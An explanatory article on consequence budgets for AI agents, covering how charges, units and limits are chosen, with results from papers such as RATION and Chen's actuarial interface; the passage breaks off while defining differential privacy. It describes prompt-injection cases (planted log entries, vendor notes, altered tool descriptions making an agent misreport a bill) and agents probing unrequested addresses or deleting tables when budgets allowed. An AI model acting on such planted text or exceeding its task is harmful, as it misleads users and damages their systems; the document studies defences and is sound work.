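# Choosing units, sizes and currencies for AI agent consequence budgets

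## What a consequence budget is and what has to be chosen

A consequence budget is a cap on the estimated harm an AI agent may do within a set period before it must stop or ask a person. It is a form of access control, the branch of computer security that governs what people and programs may do on a system. Access rules normally sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and a budget also keeps a running estimate of the harm from the permitted ones.

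*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI models that work on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. Each tool call is one step of that loop, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, and the model uses the result to choose the next call. The user supplies only the task, in ordinary language.

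In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk to a conference of AI engineers, Malhotra (2026) described an incident that illustrates the case for a numerical budget. Sachin Malhotra works at the AI company Anthropic, on the team that maintains its systems for testing and merging code. An agent there was assigned to delete workloads (programs running on a shared cluster of machines) that nobody needed any more. One stage of its pipeline returned nothing, so the filter for stale workloads was lost and the remaining criteria matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, along with work belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long-running training jobs, and Malhotra said some of those may not have saved their progress.

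Nobody had attacked the agent. It was using Malhotra's access token, a credential that carries its owner's rights, and he had the right to make each of the 200 deletions. Removing the right to delete would have prevented the accident, but it would also have stopped the agent from tidying up, and an engineer would have had to go back to deleting workloads by hand. The permission could only allow or forbid deletion, not limit how many workloads the agent deleted.

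### Why narrower permissions do not settle it

The standard remedy in computer security is the principle of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access the job requires. The principle suits phone apps well because the developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions at installation, and a reviewer can check the list against the code.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers host and discuss code. The least-privilege policy for that request lets the agent open one page and write in one comment box, and nobody could have specified it before the request arrived. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. By then the agent may have read text from strangers, some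 of which could contain instructions planted to steer it (an attack known as prompt injection).

In practice people grant agents too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a common kind of token for GitHub, a code-hosting site. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. But the next job, fixing a failing build, needs write access, so a token limited to the first job's tools would not work for the second. The alternative is to grant narrow access and prompt the user to approve each extension. The paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such prompts. That figure alone is not proof of carelessness, since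 most of the requests may have been fine, but it is hardly evidence of close scrutiny.

Some papers treat the problem as easier. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), least privilege for each task has been the stated ideal since Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, and firms settled for permissions by job role only because no one could re-issue a human employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for a scope that adjusts as the task changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious, because a task description can be ambiguous and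 a manipulated prompt may request a wider scope than the user intended.

Even if software can fit permissions to each task perfectly, the cleanup agent would still have held the right to delete, because deletion was its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes finer levels at which to apply least privilege, including the arguments of a call, which here are the particular workloads the agent may name. A correct list of those workloads would have saved the 200, but drawing up that list was the task, and the bug was in that step. A cap on the number of deletions needs much less foresight. An engineer can judge that deleting more than 30 workloads in an hour would be strange without knowing which ones will be stale next Tuesday.

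### The rule

A consequence budget works like an account. Each action has a charge, the amount it takes from the budget, and the unit is what the charge counts: dollars, records disclosed, minutes of outage. The ledger is the running account of charges for an agent, a workflow or a whole organisation. The limit is the most that the ledger may show in one period, and the period is the time over which charges add up before the budget refills. Write S for the sum of the charges already made in the period, c for the charge on the action the agent now proposes, and L for the limit. The action goes ahead only if

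S + c ≤ L

and otherwise the agent must stop or ask. With an invented limit of 30 workloads an hour, and a charge of one for each workload, the cleanup might have gone like this:

| Request | Sum if it goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 12 workloads | 0 + 12 = 12 | Proceeds |
| Delete 15 more | 12 + 15 = 27 | Proceeds |
| Delete the other 173 | 27 + 173 = 200 | Agent must stop or ask |

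The token permits all three lines. After the third, 3 of the 30 remain, so a request for three deletions would still pass. When the hour ends, the agent gets its full 30 back without anyone's approval.

If the budget is checked only after an action, that action can take the total over the limit. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), the software that runs the agents checks before each action, and its total includes charges reserved for actions it has approved but not yet confirmed as complete. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for military agents, scores each tool call between 0 and 1 and has the agent pause for renewed authorisation once the total reaches a budget set by the commander. Read literally, that formula lets the last action exceed the budget. For example, an agent with a total of 4.9 and a budget of 5 may still take an action scored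 1, and pauses at 5.9.

The running sum also catches harm that comes from several actions together rather than from any single one. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, and one restart is harmless, but repeated restarts keep the service down. The paper's remedy has the same outline as the rule above. It assigns a number to the risk of each access, adds up the numbers, and compares the total with a set threshold.

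However, some failures that build up over several steps do not depend on an amount. In the example that opens *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note divert the agent midway, and it then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Approving that step completes a workflow that the user had ruled out. A ledger that counts emails would count this one the same as any other. The paper proposes recording where each file's contents came from. A budget would help only if somebody had already decided how much of it sending that data should use.

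### Rate limits, tripwires and the undo test

Malhotra's own version of a budget covers how much an agent can do, how quickly, what it can undo by itself and who will notice. The part closest to the rule is the rate limit, which caps the number of disruptive actions in a time window, with an allowance that refills as time passes. After the deletions, a neighbouring team at Anthropic installed a rate limit that caps deletes at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace (a named partition of the cluster). People can bypass it in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent can only ask a human to run the command.

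A tripwire, by contrast, records low-consequence actions without blocking them and alerts someone when the total looks unusual. Malhotra's team had an agent that opened an investigation whenever a test job failed, and one morning the hourly count of investigations rose far enough above normal to page the engineer on duty. Each investigation was reasonable by itself, but dozens of them stemmed from a single infrastructure failure, so the team told the agent to look for shared causes first.

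The undo test helps decide how tight the other controls should be, based on whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the result would be if it got the action wrong. If the agent can roll back and the possible damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it through. Otherwise, a second person has to approve it.

Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have halted the cleanup after a few tens of workloads. This is one engineer's untested judgement about one incident, and losing a few tens of workloads could still be serious if they include a training job that nobody can resume. The rate limit counts every workload as one, so he uses the undo test to cover what the count misses. The agent cannot restore a running job in a colleague's namespace, so he concludes that deletions beyond the cap should wait for a human.

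### What the rule leaves open

In the table, deleting an idle test and deleting a training job three weeks into its run both count as one. Someone has to decide whether the budget should count the deletion itself, the work lost with it, or only the work that no backup can restore. That decision is tied to the choice of unit, because the same two deletions will rank differently when measured in workloads, hours of lost computing or dollars.

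An agent that can delete jobs and email customers can do more than one kind of harm. Its owner can set a separate limit for each kind, or convert all the harms into a currency, a single unit that lets different harms be added together. An American advisory group proposed such a currency, risk tokens, in 2004.

The 30 in the example was arbitrary. Engineers who run online services already use error budgets, and company boards issue statements of risk appetite, but turning either into a limit for an agent takes further steps. The period matters as much as the size, because a limit of 30 deletions an hour allows 720 a day, and an agent that deletes steadily through the night at a slower rate never reaches it.

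Another choice is who sets the budget. The engineer whose token the agent uses wants the cleanup done. The colleague whose training job shares the cluster would probably pick a lower number, and the team that runs the cluster may disagree with both.

### Other names, and other budgets

"Consequence budget" is not a standard term, and the literature uses several others for roughly the same idea. Sahoo uses "irreversibility budget" for a sum of abstract scores. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use the same term but charge each action its residual loss, which is what remains lost after refunds, restoration and other recovery. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows the term "reserve capital" from insurance, where an insurer sets money aside against each risk it covers. Chen's system prices each action before it runs and allows it only if the price fits within the remaining reserve. Otherwise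 the system substitutes a weaker action, such as a draft for a person to approve, or passes the request to a human.

"Risk budget" is the name used most loosely. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, it is a ceiling on the probability that a proposed change violates policy. The formula applies to each change separately, with nothing carried over to the next. Parkinson and colleagues' budget does carry over, but it measures access. Each minute that an agent holds extra permissions reduces the budget, whether or not the agent uses them.

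In commercial software, the word "budget" alone mostly refers to running costs. *Budget*, a documentation page from the software company Docker, describes limits on the money, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or working time that a single run may use. Such a limit stops an agent that keeps running, but it would not have saved the workloads of Malhotra's colleagues, which were gone in a minute and a half of working time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, also sets budgets for tool calls, tokens and spending. It adds a budget for the number of changes in a time window, which is a consequence budget of the simplest kind. These budgets are meant to stop runaway loops, which the paper describes as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker.

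### The assumption underneath

The rule needs a value for c before the action happens, so it assumes that someone can estimate the action's effects. Counting is easier than estimating harm, but even a count can mislead. If the cluster had offered a single command to delete everything that matched a filter, a ledger that counted tool calls would have recorded one call, however much the command deleted. Harm can be hard to estimate even after the event. Malhotra had every reason to find out, but could say only that some of the training jobs may have been past recovery.

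Mohammadi and Bindschaedler state that the ledger guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit. The actual loss can still exceed it when prices are out of date, when someone has declared an action as a type with a lower charge, or when many losses share a cause that the prices ignored. For some actions, estimates are of little use because the full harm is immediate and permanent. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of disclosure, since a secret can get out in seconds. They would exclude actions whose misuse cannot be undone from the budget, and either forbid them or require a person's approval each time.

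## Decide what each action is charged

There are five common ways to set c, the charge in the rule S + c ≤ L. The simplest is a count, which charges one for each action. Face value charges the full amount that the action commits, such as the price of a purchase. Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by probability. Residual loss is what remains after refunds and repairs, and a high quantile of it is an amount it will not exceed with a stated probability, say 95%. Realised loss is the loss that actually occurred, and it enters the ledger only once it is known.

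### One order under five charges

Suppose an agent orders $1,000 of machine parts from a supplier that accepts returns within 30 days for a 10% fee. Out of every 1,000 such orders, 940 are correct and lose the firm nothing. Another 55 are wrong, but the firm returns the parts in time and loses $100 on each order. The last 5 are wrong and nobody notices until the 30 days are over, so the firm loses the full $1,000 on each. These figures and the $5,000 limit in the table are invented.

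| Basis | Charge for the order | Orders that fit under $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | Needs a limit in orders instead |
| Face value | $1,000 | 5 |
| Expected loss | $10.50 | 476 |
| 95th percentile of residual loss | $100 | 50 |
| Realised loss | $0, $100 or $1,000, up to 30 days later | No fixed number |

The count would charge the same for $1,000 of parts as for $100,000. Face value accounts for the order's size, and the total stays at $1,000 if the agent splits the order into ten. But face value ignores the refund and the fact that most orders are correct, so the agent has to stop after five purchases that will probably cost the firm nothing.

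The expected loss per order is 0.055 × $100 + 0.005 × $1,000 = $10.50. This figure doesn't measure how much losses vary around the average. The 476 orders that fit under the $5,000 limit lose just under $5,000 in total on average, so even if orders go wrong independently, the actual total will exceed the limit a little under half the time.

The 95th percentile is $100, because 940 orders in 1,000 lose nothing and 995 lose $100 or less. It doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond that point. If an unreturned wrong part also stopped a production line and brought the loss to $100,000, the 95th percentile would still be $100, but the expected loss would rise to $505.50. A charge set at the 95th percentile can therefore be lower than the expected loss, even though it sounds cautious.

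Realised loss records what an order actually cost, but it is known too late to stop the agent. An agent with a mistaken part number could place 400 orders on its first day while the ledger still showed zero.

### How RATION counts

RATION, which Du and colleagues built at the AI company Perplexity with researchers from Purdue and Rutgers universities, charges mostly by count. Before the agent starts, a language model assigns the user's request to a task category, such as correspondence or payments, then extracts any limits the request states. If the user wants a report emailed to one named colleague in at most two messages, the limits are one permitted recipient and two emails in total. A request can also cap a single action, for example at $200 per transfer.

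Few users say how much work a task should take, so RATION estimates it from past runs in the same category during which nobody attacked the agent. The agent may use only the tools it used in those runs. RATION also sets separate thresholds for tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 would cross it. With fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the largest value on record.

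While the agent works, a monitor with no language model in it checks every call and keeps a separate running total for each quantity. It blocks any call that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool outside the list. If a call crosses one of the historical thresholds, the monitor holds it and tells the agent to reread the request and propose the action again only if the task needs it. The monitor also raises that threshold by 50% so that it doesn't keep interrupting at the same level of activity.

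If the threshold started at a made-up value of 8 data-changing calls, the first three interventions would raise it to 12, 18 and 27, and the tenth would raise it above 460, so a persistent agent eventually gets through. The historical thresholds are more like delays than like the limit L, and only the totals the user states work as a budget in the strict sense.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that use planted text to try to hijack the agent. DTap covers 14 domains, including finance, travel and medicine, and an automated attacker wrote its attacks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks that force the agent to replan, and AgentDojo and ASB are older, established test sets. The researchers set the thresholds for each task using runs of other tasks. On DTap, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

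| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The comparison included 13 other defences. Some reword the prompt or scan incoming text for planted instructions, some rerun the agent to see what caused an action, and others isolate untrusted text or restrict the tools. None of them had both a lower attack success rate and a higher task completion rate than RATION on any of the four benchmarks. Tool Filter, for example, let through only 11.2% of the DTap attacks, but the agent finished just 27.3% of its tasks.

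The near-zero rates need careful interpretation. Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap but the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks, partly because GPT-5.4 with no defence already resisted nearly all the attacks in some of those tests, leaving too few successful attacks to measure.

### Whether a count measures harm

RATION combines several controls, and Du and colleagues switched them on one at a time. In DTap's telecoms domain, the limits taken from the user's request cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of permitted tools cut it to 6.4%. Adding the thresholds on calls and tokens left it at 6.4%. On AgentDyn, the thresholds cut attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. So most of RATION's protection comes from checking what the user asked for, and counting calls and tokens helps on one of the two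 test sets.

The thresholds catch some attacks because a hijacked agent tends to do more. Attacked runs on AgentDyn had more calls, more data-changing calls and more tokens than clean runs of the same requests. A high count is therefore a useful sign of unusual behaviour, but an attack doesn't have to raise the count. In one telecoms task, the user asked how much was owed on an internet bill, and the attacker had added a false billing rule to the description of the lookup tool. The tool returned $75.89, but the agent told the user $80.00. No threshold on calls could have caught this, because the agent made only the one correct call.

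The billing attack came from a harder test, in which an automated attacker knew how RATION works and could try up to 200 times per task. The attack success rate in the telecoms domain reached 15.7%. All the successes from the automated methods relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%.

Unusual behaviour can also be harmful without an attacker. Du and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks in which the requested web page was missing. Without a defence, 83.3% of the runs became unsafe, mostly because the agent probed addresses the user had never mentioned. With RATION, no runs did. They credit the running totals, but they tested the system as a whole, and 12 tasks is a small sample.

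*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, the survey of network agents, separates its budgets for tool calls, tokens and time from its ceiling on the risk of a policy violation. That seems right for tokens, since a long chain of thought harms nobody. A count of data-changing calls is a closer measure of harm, and a count of one specific act, such as deleting a workload, is closer still. But even that count measures harm well only when each act does about the same damage.

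### Charging the expected loss

Charging an action its expected loss requires estimating how likely it is to be wrong and how bad that would be. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two for every tool call. Severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at a fixed value for each tool, based on whether the tool can change data, move money or reach sensitive records. The software then adjusts it for the number of records, the amount of money and how hard the action is to undo. The probability of error comes from a raw confidence score, corrected using past actions whose outcomes are known.

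The product determines how much scrutiny the call gets. The call may run directly, or only after a check, a trial in an isolated copy of the system, or a person's approval. In a simulation of 120,000 actions, repeated 20 times, Zhang and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation for checks. When the checks went to the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of tasks still included a seriously harmful error, compared with 5.82% when they went to the actions with the highest product. Using severity alone lowered this to 4.38%, so severity was a more useful guide than likelihood, but it left more total harm than using the product did (an average of 0.136 per task against 0.120).

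In the same simulation, adding a consequence budget raised the rate of serious errors. The full CASEL method, which also weighs the resources each kind of check uses, left 7.02% of tasks with a serious error. Zhang and colleagues then added a ledger of expected losses, which required scrutiny of every further action once an agent had used up its budget, and the rate rose to 11.82%. The ledger forced checks on harmless actions late in a task, which left fewer checks for other actions because total computing was held equal. The share of actions sent to a person also halved, from 8.7% to 4.3%, and for a given number of approvals the ledger made no difference to harm.

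This counts against using a running total to decide where checks should go. It is weaker evidence about a budget that makes the agent stop, because the simulated agent carried on with checks after its budget ran out. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how well each safeguard works, including that a person's approval prevents 96% of errors.

The expected total loss equals the sum of the actions' expected losses, even when one mistake spoils many actions at once. Quantiles do not generally add this way. Zhang and colleagues show that a budget bounds the expected harm if every charge is at least as large as the action's true expected harm. But an estimate that is right on average will be too low for some actions, and an agent may happen to choose those.

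### The Actuarial Action Interface

Other designs charge for a bad-case loss rather than the average loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge a quantile of residual loss across a fleet of agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares each step's estimated tail risk (the risk of unusually large losses) with the remaining budget. If a step would exceed the budget, the agent has to generate a different one.

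Chen's Actuarial Action Interface, the reserve system mentioned earlier, sorts every action into one of seven classes. The class determines the action's weaker substitute, called the safe default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Issue a small coupon | The action itself |
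| Modifying write | Change an address | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
| Destructive | Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| High monetary | Issue a large refund | Draft it for a person's approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

The first three classes run without charge. Software assigns the class from the tool's declared effects, not its name, and first checks whether the action makes a commitment to an outside party. The $1,000 order binds a supplier, so it would be an external commitment whatever its price. A fixed cap separates low from high monetary actions. The cap doesn't rise with the budget, so an agent with a large budget can't have its large refunds treated as small ones. When the agent's request is garbled, the system considers up to five plausible readings and sets aside the largest reserve any of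 them would require.

The charge has two parts. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of its safe default. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, writes it as

toll = ρ(loss if the action runs) − ρ(loss if the safe default runs)

where ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number and gives large losses extra weight. Chen's standard choice is ρ(Y) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γY)], in which E is the average over possible outcomes and a larger γ means more caution. If passing the order to a person costs nothing, a γ of 0.001 per dollar gives a toll of about $14, slightly above the expected loss of $10.50. A γ of 0.01 gives about $471. The formula leaves that choice to whoever writes the contract, and here it changes the charge more than thirtyfold.

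The second part is a safety margin. The toll and the margin together make up the reserve, which is the amount deducted from the budget. The margin has to be large enough that the extra loss from the action will probably stay within the reserve. Chen wants this to hold for a whole run with, for example, 95% probability, and divides the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among the steps. Over 50 steps, each step's loss may exceed its reserve with a probability of only 0.1%. The reserve for the order must therefore cover the 99.9th percentile of the loss, which is $1,000, so the guarantee over a long run brings the charge back to face value.

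If the loss is smaller than the reserve, the agent doesn't get the difference back. The system records realised losses so that somebody can improve the prices later, but in the experiments those losses never changed the budget.

### Capital needed, and where the losses come from

Chen measured how much authority agents would get at different budgets. Authority is the share of their proposed actions that the system lets through, and in most of the tests larger commitments count for more. The table gives the reserve capital needed to release half of that authority.

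| Environment | Source of the actions | Capital for half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with 5 scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published agent transcripts | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent transcripts | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest. One passage in the paper places the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but 6,457 agrees better with the paper's other results. Because the charge for this one action is so large, the average loss depended largely on whether the budget covered it. At a budget of 6,250, no run deleted the table, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, which was enough for the deletion, 53% of the runs deleted the table, and the average loss was $947.

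The tradeoff was more gradual in the refund simulator. A budget of 400 released 63% of the authority at an average loss of $52, and a budget of 1,000 released all of it at $302. The remaining 37% of the authority accounted for most of the loss.

According to Chen, the order of the four environments follows how hard their worst actions are to undo. That is plausible, but the loss figures are largely Chen's own inputs. The refund losses come from a synthetic model that charges for wrongful refunds, fraud, compliance failures and refusing legitimate customers. The retail and airline figures are proxies computed from old transcripts, without simulating what happened next. The database was real, but Chen assumed the cost of damaging it. So the 22-fold spread shows that one budget won't suit every kind of work, but a firm can't use it to work out how much capital its own database agent needs. Chen's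 theory paper lists three sources of loss distributions for real use: a sandbox simulator, a causal model of the system, or estimates from logged behaviour.

The prices also look very cautious. In a live test on the database, the reserve for deleting the table was about 6,359, while the assumed loss was $1,350.

In that live test, three models each worked on two cleanup tasks, five times under each setting. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented all losses in all 30 runs, but the harmful action in each task needed a reserve of well over 5,000 and could never have fitted within that budget. After a refusal on the task where the danger was deleting a table, GPT-5.4-mini proposed an average of 2.0 further priced actions, DeepSeek-V3.1 1.4 and GPT-4.1-mini 1.0. On the task of removing old rows, the order reversed, with GPT-4.1-mini at 2.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 at 2.0 and GPT-5.4-mini at 1.2.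 Five runs are too few to rank the models, and several of the uncertainty ranges overlap.

With a budget of 6,500, enough to cover the deletion, both GPT models deleted the table in every run, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs out of five. Under the same limit and charges, the average loss was $1,350 for the GPT models and $540 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### What each basis needs

A count needs the least data, and anyone can audit it. It suits actions that resemble each other. Someone can choose the limit by judgement, or take it from logs of ordinary runs as RATION does. A firm without logs can generate synthetic requests instead, but its agent may then complete fewer ordinary tasks. When Du and colleagues built the thresholds and tool lists from synthetic requests, attack success rose by less than one percentage point on every benchmark, but the share of ASB tasks completed when there was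 no attack fell from 80% to 48%.

Charging face value requires only the amount in the request. It uses no probabilities, so nobody can shrink the charge with an optimistic estimate. It is a sensible starting point for payments when a firm has no record of losses, especially if the firm cannot get the money back. It cannot be used for actions that have no price, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

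Expected loss makes sense for frequent, small actions, where good and bad luck average out. Calculating it requires past actions with known outcomes and a severity for each kind of error. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their probabilities on 40,000 simulated actions in each repetition, far more than most firms could label by hand.

A high quantile works better for a few large actions, where one bad outcome could use up the budget, but estimating it depends on the events that logs are least likely to contain. In the parts example, a firm with records of 100 orders has about a 61% chance of never having recorded a $1,000 loss. It might then set the 99.9th percentile at $100, a tenth of the right figure. Old logs can also be misleading if the agent's behaviour depends on the charges. Chen points out that the usual statistical guarantees may fail in that case, and the live test suggests that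 behaviour does depend on the charges, since models that were refused once came back with new proposals.

Charging realised loss requires a way to measure damage and enough time for the damage to show. It can work on its own where losses are small and appear within minutes. Elsewhere it is best used to correct the other charges. For example, a firm could start by charging $1,000 for each parts order, record what happens to the orders, and lower the charge once it has seen enough returns.

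## Choose a unit for each kind of harm

Money was the obvious unit for the parts order in the last section, because everything that could go wrong with it would cost the firm money. An agent that also reads customer files, restarts services and writes to clients can do harm that has no price, so someone has to decide what to count for each kind of harm.

### Money

Even a limit stated in dollars is ambiguous. Suppose a purchasing agent spends a day ordering parts for a workshop and gets one order wrong. The figures are invented.

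| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running costs (tokens and computing) | $14 |
| Payments (ten orders) | $6,000 |
| Gross loss (one wrong order for $1,000, plus $60 of staff time) | $1,060 |
| Net loss (after a $900 refund) | $160 |

A $500 daily cap on running costs would never stop this agent, but the same cap on payments would stop it within an order or two. The gross loss is over the cap, though the net loss is well under it.

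Running costs are easy to meter, but they measure how much the agent worked rather than how much harm it did. Payments count against the budget at face value, which is known before the action but only loosely related to the harm.

Gross and net loss come closest to measuring harm itself, and the choice between them depends mostly on timing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital, tells banks to record losses net of recoveries, and to count a recovery only once they have received the money. A ledger that followed this rule would show $1,060 until the supplier's refund arrived, and $160 afterwards. Without such a rule, a refund the supplier disputes could free up budget for more orders.

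Net loss can mislead because it measures only one party's loss. An agent that overcharges 1,000 customers by $20 each leaves the firm $20,000 better off until somebody complains, so a ledger built on the firm's accounts would show a gain. An insurance payout also lowers the firm's net loss, but the insurer bears the cost. If the budget is meant to limit harm to anyone outside the firm, the ledger has to record their losses separately.

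There is no long record of losses caused by AI agents, and the closest large dataset covers security incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from public sources. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a reported loss, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million and the 95th percentile was $32 million. The mean is 23 times the median, so it is a poor guide to what an incident usually costs. The figures mostly cover direct losses, such as response costs and lost revenue, because indirect losses are rarely reported publicly.

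The same dollar loss also hurts a small firm more than a large one. Victims with revenue under $100 million had a median loss of $357,000, compared with $2.2 million for those with revenue over $10 billion, but the smaller firms lost far more relative to their revenue. In the worst 5% of all incidents, the loss exceeded the victim's annual revenue. A group of companies that sets one dollar limit for all its subsidiaries may therefore want to check that limit against the revenue of the smallest.

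### Disclosed data

The simplest unit for disclosure is the record, one entry about a person or transaction. Software can count the records in a file before an agent sends it, and an auditor can recount them later.

But a plain count gives a mailing-list entry the same value as a psychiatric history, whoever receives it. Weights can account for both the sensitivity of the record and the recipient. Suppose a firm gives an order record a weight of 1 and a medical record a weight of 20, then multiplies by 1 if the recipient is an auditor under contract and by 10 if it is an unknown outsider. Sending 500 order records to the auditor uses 500 × 1 × 1 = 500 points. Sending 40 medical records to a mistyped address uses 40 × 20 × 10 = 8,000 points, though a plain count would rank it as the smaller harm.

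The weights in this example are invented, and a real firm would also have to set its weights by judgement, because it couldn't work out from its logs whether a medical record is 20 times as sensitive as an order. Weighting records also doesn't help with documents that contain none, such as a one-line email that reveals the price of a planned merger.

#### Cost per record

Many firms instead multiply the number of records by a standard price. They usually take the price from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, the average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before. The sample was 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average for American organisations was $11.5 million, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

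The price per record comes from the same series. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an article on the 2025 edition, gives $166 for a customer's personal record and $161 for an employee's. Both figures appear in a passage on breaches involving shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval).

The flat price per record isn't useful because cost doesn't rise in proportion to the number of records. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) divided the loss in each incident by the number of records affected. The result was less than $8 a record for a quarter of incidents and more than $4,376 for another quarter, while the flat price at the time was $161. Small breaches cost far more than $161 a record, and the very largest cost pennies a record.

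This is partly because a breach has costs that barely depend on its size, such as investigators and lawyers. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* quotes a line that researchers fitted to Ponemon's 2014 data: loss = $2,862,000 + $103 × records. For a breach of 1,000 records this gives $2,965,000, of which the records account for 3.5%. The line shouldn't be used for breaches that small, since the study's sample consists of larger ones, but a flat price per record has the same problem.

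Cyentia offers a table of probabilities as an alternative to the flat price. The table below compares some of Cyentia's figures with that price. The medians in the last column are interpolated between the published probabilities.

| Records | Cost at $161 each | Chance of losing $1m or more | Chance of losing $100m or more | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.6 million | 35.6% | 1.8% | about $0.4 million |
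| 1 million | $161 million | 56.2% | 5.7% | about $1.5 million |
| 100 million | $16.1 billion | 75.2% | 14.5% | about $6 million |

Each tenfold increase in records roughly doubles the median loss, which is a problem for a ledger that has to add charges. If an agent leaks 10,000 records on ten occasions and the ledger charges the median each time, the total is about $3.8 million. A single leak of all 100,000 would cost about $0.76 million. The right figure depends on whether the ten leaks turn out to be one incident, with one investigation and one lawsuit, which can't be known in advance. Counting records avoids this problem because the total is 100,000 either way.

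A flat price per record is often far off even for the mid-sized breaches that Ponemon studies, which may be the only ones it is meant for. When Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tests it on those breaches alone, the estimate has about a 74% chance of being wrong by 100% or more, and about a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten.

Sasha Romanosky, an economist at the research organisation RAND, found much lower costs than IBM does. Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* quotes Romanosky's estimate that a typical incident cost less than $200,000, or 0.4% of the firm's annual revenue. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), he considered the costs of investigation, notifying consumers, customer support, identity-theft insurance or credit monitoring, and legal action. IBM's average also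 includes lost business, and because it is a mean, it gives more weight to the worst cases. Romanosky's cost model used the number of records, but also the firm's revenue and industry, whether the incident was malicious and how likely a lawsuit was.

The cost of an agent's mistake depends heavily on the type of incident it causes. An agent that attaches the wrong file to an email causes an accidental disclosure, which usually costs much less than an attack. Cyentia Institute's 2025 study put the median loss in 2024 at about $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse, and $3.2 million for ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's systems and demand payment. A firm that charged its agent IBM's average for every misdirected file would be far too strict in most cases. But a tenth of those disclosures and misuses cost $1.6 million or more, and charging $6,900 would be too lenient for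 them.

All of these figures are costs to the organisation that lost the data. They include harm to people outside it only if the organisation had to pay for that harm.

### Epsilon

Differential privacy uses a number called epsilon (ε) to measure how much an answer can reveal about any one person in a dataset. The answer has to include random noise. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the American standards agency, gives advice on assessing claims of differential privacy.

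Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. Let M be the procedure that produces the answer and O any set of possible answers. M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every O,

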